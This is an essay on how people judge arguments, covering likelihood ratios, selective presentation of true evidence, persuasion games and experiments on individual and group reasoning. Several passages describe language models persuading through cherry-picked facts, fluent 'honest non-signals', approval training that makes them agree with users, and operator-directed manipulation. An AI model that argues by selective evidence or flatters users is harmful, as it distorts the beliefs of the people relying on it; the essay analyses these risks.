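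Alexander writes that logic, done properly, can prove only true things. This holds for proofs from true premises, such as the proof that the ball costs 5 cents. But most arguments about health or politics only offer evidence that makes a conclusion more likely, and nearly every false conclusion has some evidence in its favour. So the truth has an advantage only on average, and on some subjects it may have none. In a later essay, Alexander asked whether falsehood sometimes has the advantage instead. He had been reading about cultural evolution, the process by which useful customs can spread without anyone understanding them. If people can't explain why a useful custom works, a critic who points out its drawbacks will win the debate despite being wrong.

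### Argument strength as a likelihood ratio

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false has a ratio of 3. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

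A person updates a belief by multiplying its odds by the ratio. Someone who is 50% confident has odds of 1 to 1, and a ratio of 3 changes them to 3 to 1, or 75%. If several pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false, the person multiplies by each ratio in turn.

In Oaksford's bird sanctuary, 5 of every 10 white birds are swans, but only 5 of every 90 other birds are. A white bird is nine times as likely to be a swan as a bird of another colour, so "it's a swan" has a ratio of 9 in favour of "it's white". The other visitor argues that a bird is not white because it is not a swan. That argument has a ratio of only about 1.9, because 85 of the 90 non-white birds (94%) are not swans, compared with 5 of the 10 white birds (50%).

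The ratio also depends on how the evidence reached the listener. The figures above apply if a visitor picks a bird at random and it is a swan. But if a guide has promised to point out a swan whatever happens, visitors learn nothing about how many swans there are when the guide points one out. Listeners who hear only the evidence a speaker has chosen therefore need to ask how likely the speaker was to find similar evidence even if the claim were false.

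### The same true facts after a wider search

In this made-up example, a claim is as likely to be true as false. There are many independent items of evidence about it, and each favours the truth with probability 0.6. An item therefore supports the claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. One supporting item, drawn at random, has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

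The truth has a modest advantage here. If someone looks at 20 random items, most will favour the truth 76% of the time and most will favour the falsehood 13% of the time, with the rest being ties. With 100 items, most will favour the truth about 97% of the time. Alexander calls truth a weak signal, and in this example the signal gets stronger as people look at more evidence.

Now a speaker who wants the listener to believe the claim presents six accurate items that all support it. A listener who takes them for a random sample raises 1.5 to the sixth power, gets a ratio of 11.4, and goes from 50% confidence to about 92%.

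But suppose the speaker looked through more items and picked out six that were favourable. The listener can then conclude only that the search turned up at least six. For a search of *n* items, the chance of finding at least six is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) for every *k* from 6 to *n*. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and *p* is the chance that an item is favourable, which is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false.

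| How the speaker got six supporting items | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence the items justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew six at random, and all were favourable | 4.7% | 0.4% | 11.4 | 92% |
| Searched 8 and found at least six | 31.5% | 5.0% | 6.3 | 86% |
| Searched 20 and found at least six | 99.8% | 87.4% | 1.14 | 53% |

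The six items are equally true in every row, but they become less informative as the search widens, because a wide search will usually find six favourable items even for a false claim. If the speaker can search 20 items, they will find six favourable ones for a false claim 87% of the time, and a listener who doesn't account for the selection will then be 92% confident that the claim is true. A listener who ignores the speaker stays at 50% and does much better. In this case, responding to evidence does harm even though the listener has handled each item correctly.

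A listener who knows about the search isn't fooled but learns almost nothing, even when the claim is true and the speaker believes it. After a search of 20 items, the speaker would need to show at least 12 favourable ones to justify about 91% confidence. Real speakers also choose the strongest items they find, and their items often overlap. Both would make a listener who multiplies the ratios even more overconfident.

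This complicates one of the advantages that Mercier and Sperber claim for arguments, that a listener can judge them without trusting the speaker. The listener can check that each of the six items is true and supports the claim, but can't tell from the items how many others the speaker looked at. The listener needs to know something about the speaker to judge that, so trust still matters.

The example also suggests why taking arguments at close to face value may have worked fairly well among people. Mercier expects people to offer the first passable reason that comes to mind, and someone who searches so little is closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. A large language model can draw on far more material and keep searching for longer. If it can find good points for either side of almost any question, then finding six for one side is very weak evidence that the side is right.

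Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, analyzed how a fully rational listener should respond to a speaker's hidden search for evidence. In one of their examples, a girl who wants to go to a party tells her parents that Ann and Susan are allowed to go. This is true, and it is relevant because Ann's and Susan's parents presumably think the party is safe. But she may also have asked several other friends whose parents said no.

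In their model, each attempt to find an argument takes the speaker effort, and the listener can't see how many attempts the speaker makes. The speaker can still persuade the listener by presenting as many arguments as the listener demands, because someone with a false claim would probably give up before finding that many. When the claim is false, attempts fail more often, and each failure makes the speaker more pessimistic about the next attempt.

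So the arguments are informative because searching for them takes effort. If searching becomes easier, or the speaker has more to gain, the listener should demand more arguments. Felgenhauer and Schulte also consider a listener who can take in only a limited number, such as a journal editor reading a paper. If searching is easy enough or the stakes are high enough, this listener can't be persuaded. A rational listener with limited patience would then have to disregard a tireless arguer even when it was right. People could therefore miss out on true beliefs without being deceived.

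### Convincing arguments that a listener cannot check

Alexander had reached a similar conclusion in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he later reposted on Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who had rewritten ancient history around theories that professional historians reject. Velikovsky's book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped switching sides only after reading other unorthodox authors, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. Since most of them had to be wrong, he concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless as evidence in this field, and he decided to believe the professors.

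Likelihood ratios apply here too, with the listener's own reaction as the evidence. If false arguments in some field seem convincing as often as true ones, finding an argument convincing has a ratio of 1. Alexander concludes that he should then keep his previous opinion even if he can't find a flaw in the argument. He thinks most people are in this position on most subjects, and that those who refuse to be talked into anything "weird" are sensibly protecting themselves from swindlers and politicians. He suggests that some engineers become terrorists because they are clever enough never to have been hurt by believing a bad argument, but he offers no direct evidence for this.

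He recognises that if everyone always refused to follow strange arguments, nobody would discover that an accepted view was wrong. He is glad that some people never learn this habit, and he still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for bad arguments.

Alexander and Mercier agree that stubbornness can be sensible, but Alexander's essay gives less support than this suggests to the idea that responding to good arguments protects people. Alexander is safe from Velikovsky because he has stopped responding to arguments about ancient history. He learned to stop only after reading several authors who contradicted one another, and a person who has met only one brilliant arguer hasn't had that warning.

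When listeners can check an argument for themselves, the reason for refusing to be persuaded by it disappears. In the bat-and-ball problem, anyone can add up the two prices, so a false proof is much less likely than a correct one to survive inspection. But a reader of ancient history may follow every step of an argument without knowing which inscriptions the author left out.

Listeners who can't judge the evidence may judge the speaker instead. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that conversational AI may make judging the speaker unreliable too. People who talk fluently about a technical subject usually know something about it. When they patiently help someone, they give up time, which suggests goodwill. Language models produce fluent, patient answers with almost no effort, whether or not the answers are right. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The model's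 fluency and helpfulness are real, but they don't indicate knowledge or goodwill as they would in a person.

People have long coped with advertisers who say their product is the best. Maynard thinks this is because they can see that such claims take little effort to make and that the advertiser wants their money. A model's answer, by contrast, looks as if it took effort and addresses the user's own question. The model does not obviously gain from being believed, though the organisation that runs it may well. Maynard adds that users can also leave the judging to the model by asking it whether an argument is good, and that developers who train models on people's approval tend to produce models that agree with the user.

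Some of the evidence Maynard cites is good. In experiments, people rate statements that are easier to process as more likely to be true, even when they know better, and warnings don't remove the effect. He also cites weak evidence, such as a study of 666 people in which those who used AI more were less inclined to think critically. As he says, uncritical people may use AI more. Nobody had directly tested his hypothesis when he wrote. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice mistakes, and are good at finding reasons for what they have come to believe, but they could equally well learn from experience when to distrust AI.

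Maynard and Mercier use the same theory of epistemic vigilance but disagree about what people do by default. Maynard thinks people provisionally accept a message unless something makes them doubt it, while Mercier thinks they need some reason to accept a message that conflicts with what they believe. The disagreement matters most when a speaker gives listeners no grounds for suspicion. Still, people learn much of their vigilance, as they do with advertising, and Maynard expects them to be more careful when someone has warned them, when they know the subject, when they compare sources, or when they repeatedly see an AI model make mistakes. His hypothesis covers AI that its developers intend to be helpful, not deliberate manipulation, but an operator could use the same fluent and patient model to manipulate people.

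### Listeners who ask what is missing

Economists have used persuasion games to study when listeners can learn the truth from speakers who select their evidence. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes these as games in which one or more sellers try to influence buyers by giving them verifiable information. The sellers can withhold information but can't lie. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) identified conditions under which the listener does well even though every speaker is biased.

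One protection is informed scepticism. Suppose an official tester gives every furnace a certificate rating it from one (worst) to five (best), and buyers know that the salesman has the certificate. A salesman with a five will show it. Buyers who see no certificate can therefore rule out a five, so a salesman with a four will show his so that buyers don't assume his furnace is worse. The same reasoning applies to a three and a two. Only a salesman with a one has nothing to gain by showing the certificate, so buyers correctly take silence to mean a one. They learn the truth from a single biased salesman, without help from a competitor.

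The same scepticism reverses the listener's conclusion in the example of the six items. If the listener knows that the speaker examined exactly 20 items and would have shown every favourable one, six favourable items imply that the speaker withheld 14 unfavourable ones. The unfavourable items outnumber the favourable ones by eight, so the odds of the claim being true fall by a factor of 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26. The listener's confidence should drop from 50% to about 4%. A listener who knew nothing about the search would have reached 92% after seeing the same six items.

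This protection requires a listener who knows what the speaker could have shown and what the speaker wants, and who is sophisticated enough to draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts found that such a listener may not need competition between speakers. Competition is generally not enough to protect a listener who lacks that knowledge or sophistication. Two furnace salesmen may expose the faults in each other's products, but neither will mention that the customer's old furnace only needs a new part.

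Competition helps much more if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. If one speaker leaves out facts that would help the other side, the other speaker then has a reason to supply them. If one speaker shows the six favourable items, a fully informed opponent can show the 14 unfavourable ones, even if the listener didn't know they existed. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treat debate as a way for an uninformed listener to get information from two informed people who disagree. An opponent can be useful even when there is only time for part of the evidence. As Felgenhauer and Schulte summarise the idea, a debater who can't respond appropriately to the other side's argument probably has unfavourable evidence overall.

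In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that adding speakers can leave the listener worse off when disclosing verifiable information is costly. Each speaker may then disclose less because others are disclosing more.

Outside their own areas of expertise, people seldom know what a speaker could have shown, but many of the models assume that they do. In Jiang's (2019) *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, for example, everyone knows which messages a speaker with given evidence could send. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) drops the assumption that the listener knows how much evidence there is. Its example is an investor who doesn't know how many features of an investment matter, and may not realise that some investments offer tax breaks. The adviser can prove any individual point but not that there is nothing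 more to tell.

In Dziuda's analysis, a biased adviser will usually mention a few points against the recommended option, because an honest adviser would rarely have only favourable ones. A balanced presentation is therefore poor evidence of honesty. When listeners know which way the adviser might be biased, they should generally count the favourable points and ignore the concessions. The more a listener expects honesty, the more a biased adviser exaggerates. Listeners do better when they are familiar with the subject, but they can sometimes learn more from a less well-informed adviser, because it is easier to estimate what that adviser is hiding. Dziuda was not writing about AI, but by this reasoning a model's vast knowledge could make its arguments harder to interpret if there is a good chance that it is trying to persuade.

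People often lack the necessary scepticism as well. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants played a simple game where senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they repeatedly got feedback on their decisions. The game was far simpler than a conversation about politics, where people rarely get such feedback.

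A person talking to a chatbot also doesn't usually hear from an informed rival. They could ask another chatbot for the opposing case, but they would have to think to ask. These theoretical models also all assume that speakers can't invent evidence, but a language model can state things that are false, so the listener may face invented evidence as well as selectively presented evidence.

### Where the two cases make different predictions

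Good arguments should change people's minds whether responding to them protects people or exposes them. An experiment in which a chatbot persuades many people therefore supports neither view unless it also shows whether their beliefs became more accurate.

The clearest test is to have the same speaker argue for true and false conclusions with equal effort. If people are well protected, the truth advantage should be large and should grow with speakers' skill, because skilful speakers can make full use of the better arguments for true claims. If people are exposed, the advantage should shrink as speakers get better at finding material for either side. In the constructed example, a search of 8 items finds enough support for a true claim six times as often as for a false one, but a search of 20 finds enough for a false claim almost as often as for a true one. Paltering should then work nearly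 as well as outright lying.

Whether responding to good arguments protects people also depends on the subject. Both sides expect right answers to demonstrative problems to tend to persuade listeners, who can check them. They disagree about claims that listeners can't check. Mercier's account implies that people will judge these claims by their existing beliefs and what they know of the speaker, so an unfamiliar source should have little influence. If Maynard is right, a fluent and helpful source will influence them considerably even if it is unfamiliar.

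Experimenters can also keep the facts the same and change how they are presented. Maynard proposes adding hedges and signs of hesitation to a model's answers to see whether people believe them less. A large effect would mean that people are responding to polish, because people who mainly judge reasons should hardly be affected. Experimenters could also tell listeners that the speaker chose six facts from 20. Well-protected listeners should then become much less confident, while exposed ones should keep treating the six facts as a random sample.

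The two sides also disagree about how much help listeners need to judge arguments. If people judge arguments well by themselves, hearing an opponent or seeing a record of the speaker's past accuracy should improve their judgements only a little. The same help should make a large difference if people are exposed because they hear selected evidence and can't tell what is missing, provided the opponent is well informed and really wants them to reach the opposite conclusion.

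Some people are better than others at telling strong arguments from weak ones. If this skill protects them, they should be the hardest to mislead. If the case for exposure is right, then when a speaker has searched widely for true and relevant facts, they should be at least as easy to mislead as people who don't listen to arguments.

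## Experiments on how individuals judge arguments

Researchers can test how well someone judges arguments alone by presenting an argument in print or on tape and asking for a response without discussion. In 1979 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo did this with a proposal few students would welcome, a compulsory exam on everything they had learned in their main subject.

### A stake in the outcome

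Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, describe how some students in the experiment learned that the exam might come to their own university, while others learned that it might come to a distant one they hardly knew. Each student then received either strong or weak arguments for it. The strong arguments were more persuasive to students who had a stake in the outcome than to students who had none, and the weak arguments were less persuasive. Having a stake therefore seems to have made students think harder about the arguments, with mostly favourable thoughts about strong ones and unfavourable thoughts about weak ones, rather than simply making them stubborn.

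Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played recordings in favour of a proposed exam to 145 students at the University of Missouri. One strong argument was that falling test scores had recovered at other universities after they introduced such exams. One weak argument was that a friend of the speech's author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers told half the students that the exam might be introduced the following year, and the other half that it was ten years away. They also attributed the recording either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Students who would have left long before the exam arrived agreed more with the commission than with the school class. Among students who might have to take the exam, the source made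 no significant difference, and the quality of the arguments mattered more than it did for the other students.

This fits Mercier and Sperber's (2019) prediction that a listener's respect for a speaker affects how hard the listener tries to understand the speaker's reasons, but not how the listener judges those reasons after a given amount of effort. They also report a direct test in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect their evaluations. Mercier and Sperber compare this with a mathematical proof, which is just as convincing when a scoundrel presents it. But the comparison works only for arguments that are complete in themselves, not for evidence the scoundrel has selected.

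A weakness of the exam experiments is that Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if it had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in people who were asked to think about it. O'Keefe objected that this makes it true by definition that strong arguments persuade people who think about them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports a test of whether the labels meant anything more. Two judges assessed 18 of the arguments with an independent checklist, which included questions such as whether something else could explain a claimed benefit. About 90% of the judges' answers were favourable and 3% unfavourable for the strong arguments, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones, so the strong arguments were better by this standard too. Some of the weak arguments were also very easy to dismiss. For example, one supposed advantage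 of the exam was that it would make students more anxious.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the main result. Johnson and Eagly pooled the experiments that compared people who had a practical stake with people who did not. Across all the experiments, a stake made strong arguments more persuasive by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and weak arguments less persuasive by 0.26. But the effect appeared only in those by a group of researchers with links to Ohio State University, including Petty and Cacioppo. In everyone else's experiments, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero for both kinds of argument. Johnson and Eagly looked for a difference in method that would explain this but found none. A doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, found some support for the original result in two experiments,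 but argued that a stake makes people more even-handed only when they know very little about the topic.

Involvement has a different effect when an issue touches people's values, as abortion does. In studies of such issues, the most involved people changed their minds less than others did, though the gap was smaller when the arguments were strong. It was 0.58 standard deviations for weak arguments and 0.28 for strong ones.

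### Sound and unsound arguments about the same problem

Trouche and colleagues avoided the difficulty of defining a strong argument by using problems with a provable answer. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris worked on the three problems in Frederick's test, including the bat-and-ball problem. After answering each one, they read a short printed argument and could change their answer.

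The arguments came from earlier participants, who had explained their answers aloud. For each problem, the researchers chose two explanations of the right answer and two of the tempting wrong one, and matched them for length and complexity. If the researchers had written the arguments, they might have argued better for the answer they knew to be right. The arguments were printed, so readers could not hear how confident the speaker sounded, and none contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess".

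In 40 cases, a student who had given a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and in 18 of those cases (45%) the student switched to it. In another 35 cases, a student who was already right read an argument for a wrong answer, and none switched.

The second experiment used the problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick. Of the 166 people who had given the tempting wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading one argument for the right answer, and 62 of those could then explain it properly. None of the 19 people who had understood the problem gave up their answer. Among those who were wrong, 42% of the more confident half and 36% of the less confident half switched, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who rated their own reasons highly were, if anything, more likely to switch.

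To test whether the argument for the right answer had persuaded people just by sounding clever, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct, and showed people the same arguments as before. The argument for "yes" was now unsound, and only 1 person in 26 accepted it. In case their original argument was unusually persuasive, the researchers also repeated the first experiment with five sound arguments picked at random from those that participants had written, and 49% of the people who were wrong changed their minds.

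These results are some of the best evidence for the argumentative theory, because people responded to the logic of the arguments when they had almost nothing else to go on. They are weaker evidence that people resist bad arguments. On the Paul and Linda problem, those who resisted had already worked out the answer and could justify it, so the experiment doesn't show how someone with no answer yet would respond to a plausible bad argument. More than half of the people who were wrong also kept their answer after reading what amounted to a proof. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a single printed argument is a poor substitute for a conversation, in which the other person can rephrase a point or answer an objection.

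### People's own arguments under someone else's name

The theory predicts that people are less critical when they produce arguments than when they evaluate other people's. This is hard to test, because the arguments people hear usually differ from the ones they produce. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) found a way to have people produce and evaluate the same argument.

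In one online experiment, 237 Americans answered five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation from "another participant", and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the reminder falsely showed an answer they had not given, and the "other participant's" answer and explanation were their own from a few minutes earlier.

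When the researchers revealed the trick at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The true figure may be lower, because only about a third of those people could say which problem had been altered. The researchers still excluded everyone who said they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. They did so more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it supported the right one (41%). In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed, and 58% of the others rejected their own argument (69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones).

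The second experiment also measured whether producing an argument improved people's answers. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. The average score was 2.9 out of 5 both before and after. On the problem the researchers later used for the trick, people abandoned 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones while writing their arguments, so reasoning alone barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Among those who missed the trick, the share of right answers rose from 43% to 64% when they saw their own arguments presented as a stranger's.

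So people are more critical of an argument when they think someone else made it, and better at telling good arguments from bad ones, though far from perfect. In the two experiments together, people who missed the trick accepted 47 of their 81 arguments for right answers and 37 of their 113 arguments for wrong ones. An argument for a right answer was about 1.8 times as likely to be accepted, so being convinced by an argument was some evidence here that it was sound, but not strong evidence.

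Some of the improvement may also have been unrelated to judging arguments. *Discover* magazine suggested that people who missed the trick may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Those who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the trick, so those who missed it were weaker reasoners on average. Everyone whose original answer was wrong also saw the right answer presented as their own. Some may have kept it because it looked right on a second reading, or because they thought it was theirs, without finding any flaw in the argument against it.

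Trouche and colleagues think that agreeing with an argument's conclusion matters more than having produced the argument. They point to earlier experiments in which people were worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when they agreed with the conclusion, whoever had made the argument. People who produce an argument always agree with its conclusion, so they judge it less critically. If that is right, people are also likely to miss bad arguments from a speaker who tells them what they already believe.

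### People who get it right alone

People reasoning alone sometimes correct themselves. Frederick saw this in the crossed-out answers on his test papers, and in pilot studies Trouche and colleagues found that around 5% of participants changed their minds while writing a justification.

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer the bat-and-ball problem under time pressure while holding something else in memory, which left them little chance to deliberate, and then to answer again with as much time as they liked. Many of those who were right at the end had been right the first time. For them, deliberation served to check a correct intuition. This is evidence against the usual account, in which intuition gives the wrong answer, 10 cents, and slow reasoning has to correct it.

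People who give the tempting answer also seem to have some doubts about it. According to PsyPost's *We know when we're being lazy thinkers*, researchers concluded that people who unconsciously replace a hard question with an easier one seem to sense it. The doubts can't be very strong, because in a study of the bat-and-ball problem by De Neys and colleagues, people who gave the wrong answer were still more than 80% confident, compared with 95% for those who were right.

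These findings are largely compatible with the argumentative theory. According to the theory, most answers come from intuition, so correct intuitions are not evidence against it. Mercier also accepts that people reasoning alone sometimes revise a belief when they can't find a good enough reason for it. The theory would be hard to defend if people working alone regularly corrected their wrong answers and kept their right ones. In the selective laziness experiment, participants changed right and wrong answers at about the same low rate. But the experiment used unfamiliar logic problems with little at stake, and people may check their answers more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them.

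### Fallacies that come in degrees

Most everyday arguments give some support to their conclusions without proving them. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued that this is true of many arguments that textbooks list as fallacies, and that probability theory can describe how their strength varies with their content. One example is the argument from ignorance, in which someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false.

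Suppose someone argues that a drug has no dangerous side effect because no trial has found one, and that a trial would detect a real side effect half the time and never report one that didn't exist. A clean trial is then certain if the drug is safe and has a probability of 0.5 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. One clean trial should raise a listener's confidence that the drug is safe from 50% to 67%. Five independent clean trials have a combined ratio of 2^5, or 32, and should raise it from 50% to 97%. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't is much weaker. Nobody could be expected to produce such a proof even if there were no ghosts, so the ratio is about 1 and the argument provides almost no support. Both arguments treat a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it, so rejecting every argument of that form would mean rejecting good medical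 evidence.

In experiments with everyday arguments, people generally find stronger arguments more convincing. Mercier reviews several studies that found this, whether the researchers measured strength by probability theory or by the standards that philosophers apply to fallacies. For example, people give less weight to an appeal to authority if the authority is not an expert or has a conflict of interest.

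Some skill at judging arguments appears early. In one experiment that Mercier describes, three-year-olds had to decide which of two characters to believe about where a dog had gone. One said the dog went this way because she had seen it go in that direction. The other said it went this way because it went in this direction. The children tended to believe the first, although both statements were phrased as explanations. The skill takes much longer to develop on harder subjects. In another experiment, children up to age eight had difficulty telling strong from weak arguments for sharing something unequally.

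These results extend the case for good judgement beyond logic puzzles. But they mostly show that people rate one version of an argument above another when the text states the relevant difference. A reader told that five trials went well will give the argument more weight than a reader told that one did. Neither reader can tell from the argument whether another trial went badly.

### Arguments for unwelcome conclusions

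People also rate arguments differently depending on whether they like the conclusion. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) chose seven issues on which students held opposing views, including the death penalty and adoption by gay couples. Several weeks after being surveyed on their opinions, 54 students rated the strength of one short argument for each side of each issue. One argument was that the death penalty risks executing innocent people, so the country should abolish it.

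Students took longer over arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, raised more objections to them, and judged them weaker. Edwards and Smith's explanation is that people judge an argument more or less as it stands when it fits their beliefs, but when it doesn't, they search their memories for material that would undermine it, and what they find lowers their opinion of it.

For *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge took arguments from political parties and campaign groups because they wanted ones that would arouse more feeling. Across two experiments, 262 students each rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The researchers urged them to put their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Those with strong views still gave higher ratings to the arguments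 on their own side. So did those who did best on a test of political knowledge, probably because they had more material for counterarguments. After reading a balanced set of arguments, both groups tended to hold more extreme opinions than before, though Taber and Lodge note that several earlier attempts to produce such polarisation had failed.

PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes two experiments in which agreement with a reader's beliefs affected ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. The experiments included incoherent arguments whose left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with different conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers each preferred the version that matched their politics. Good arguments still received the highest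 ratings overall, so readers could still recognise them.

Mercier has two replies. The simpler one is that a person can judge an argument fairly and still reject its conclusion. Sarah may agree that Martin's shorter commute favours Brooklyn and still prefer Soho for other reasons. This explains why fair-minded people often don't change their minds, but it doesn't explain the results of these experiments, in which people rated the arguments themselves.

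His other reply is that people first evaluate an unwelcome argument objectively, then produce counterarguments to justify rejecting it. In an experiment, nobody answers those counterarguments as the other person in a conversation would, so they accumulate and people may end up more convinced that they were right. He points out that people change their minds much more readily in discussion, where someone can answer their objections.

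This is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it. People gave them after having time to think of objections, so the ratings would look the same whether first impressions were fair or biased. In 2016, Mercier himself listed as an open question whether prior beliefs bias how people evaluate an argument as they read or hear it. Counterarguments also don't easily explain why people give good ratings to nonsense they agree with. That looks more like the leniency people show towards their own arguments.

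Suspicion of unwelcome arguments gives people some protection, but it protects false beliefs as well as true ones. If Mercier is right that people resist such arguments mainly because their objections go unanswered, much of that protection should disappear when a speaker has the patience and knowledge to answer every objection, whether or not the speaker's conclusion is true.

### Arguments that readers cannot check by working them out

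The clearest evidence that people accept sound arguments and reject unsound ones comes from problems whose answers they can verify. Trouche and colleagues chose such problems for that reason, and describe them as a limiting case in which arguments are most likely to matter. They conclude that people can judge arguments by their content, but do not claim that people always do so.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* also reports an experiment at the University of Nijmegen, which suggests how much can change when readers have to assess evidence instead. Sixty students read a text in favour of a compulsory oral exam, to be introduced either at their own university the next year or at another university in about ten years. The text said the exam would lead to higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. The weak version listed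 the same benefits but gave weaker evidence for them. It mentioned that the university whose grades had risen had replaced all its lectures with tutorials during the same period. A teacher vouched for the improvement in teaching, and the evidence about salaries came from a hotel and catering school.

The weak version was just as persuasive as the strong one, even for students who might have to take the exam. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. But the students also listed what they had thought while reading, and only 2 of their 302 thoughts mentioned any of the flaws. They needed only what was on the page to notice that the tutorials might explain the higher grades. Readers who miss a problem on the page are unlikely to be better at noticing evidence that the writer has left out.

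## Experiments on reasoning in groups

People often reason much better in conversation than alone. In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students the Wason selection task. According to Trouche and colleagues, 10% to 20% solved it alone, while 70% to 80% solved it in small discussion groups.

Groups do better partly because a group is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the problem. If each person has a 10% chance of solving the task, a group of five has a 41% chance of including at least one solver (1 − 0.9^5). If each has a 20% chance, the figure is 67%. Psychologists say that "truth wins" when one member with the correct answer brings the whole group to it. Even if truth always won, groups of five would not do quite as well at either rate as Moshman and Geil's groups did. *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning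 across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) notes that some of those groups found the answer although no member had started with it. Perhaps one student saw why the 3 was no use and another saw why the 7 mattered.

Many later experiments have three stages. People solve a problem alone, discuss it in a group that has to agree on an answer, and then work alone again, often on a new problem. Researchers include the last stage because people sometimes accept a group's answer just to go along with it. The new problem has the same logical structure as the first but looks different, so someone who only copied the group's answer should do no better than before.

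### Arguments and confidence

People who have the right answer also tend to be more confident, so the rest of the group may be following their confidence rather than their arguments. Trouche and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in an experiment with 98 Swiss students, who worked on the problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick. Each student answered alone, gave a reason and rated their confidence, then discussed the problem in a group of three to five.

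The success rate rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven groups included at least one student who had solved the problem alone, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded classmates who all agreed on a wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer even though nobody had started with it.

In four of the eleven groups, a member with a wrong answer was at least as confident as anyone with the right one. In two groups, the students who were right were on average no more confident than the rest. The right answer still won every time, which is hard to explain by confidence alone, though the number of groups is very small. The researchers also left out one group that had a correct member but settled on "cannot be determined". That group had also responded to an argument, though not the one the researchers had in mind. Its members had argued that "married"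 and "not married" don't cover everyone, since someone might be widowed or in a civil union.

Afterwards, each student worked alone on two new problems. The correct answer to one of them was "cannot be determined", so a student who had merely learned to say "yes" would get it wrong. Thirty-nine percent solved both, compared with the 22% who had solved the original problem alone. But of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, only 31 solved both new problems. The others may have understood the answer only briefly, or gone along with a classmate who understood it.

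Other experimenters have found that confidence plays a larger part. In a 1997 study described by Trouche and colleagues, Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right gave the right answer. Of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong, 7 gave that partner's answer, though in some of those pairs the other partner may have been wrong too. In 2013, Aramovich and Larson found that confidence influenced people's preferences during discussion whether or not the confident person was right. They also found that the only person in a group with the right answer tended to keep quiet if unsure of it.

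Trouche and colleagues reply that some people who answer a multiple-choice question correctly have only guessed and have no argument to offer. The reply is good, but it does not cover people who understand the problem but say nothing, so their arguments cannot persuade the group.

When nobody can demonstrate an answer, it is sensible to follow confidence. In an experiment reported in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021), 21 students worked in groups of three. Each student watched a different rapid sequence of red and blue discs and judged whether a fair coin or a biased one had produced it. The same coin had produced all three sequences, but the students could not show each other what they had seen and could only report their impressions and how sure they were.

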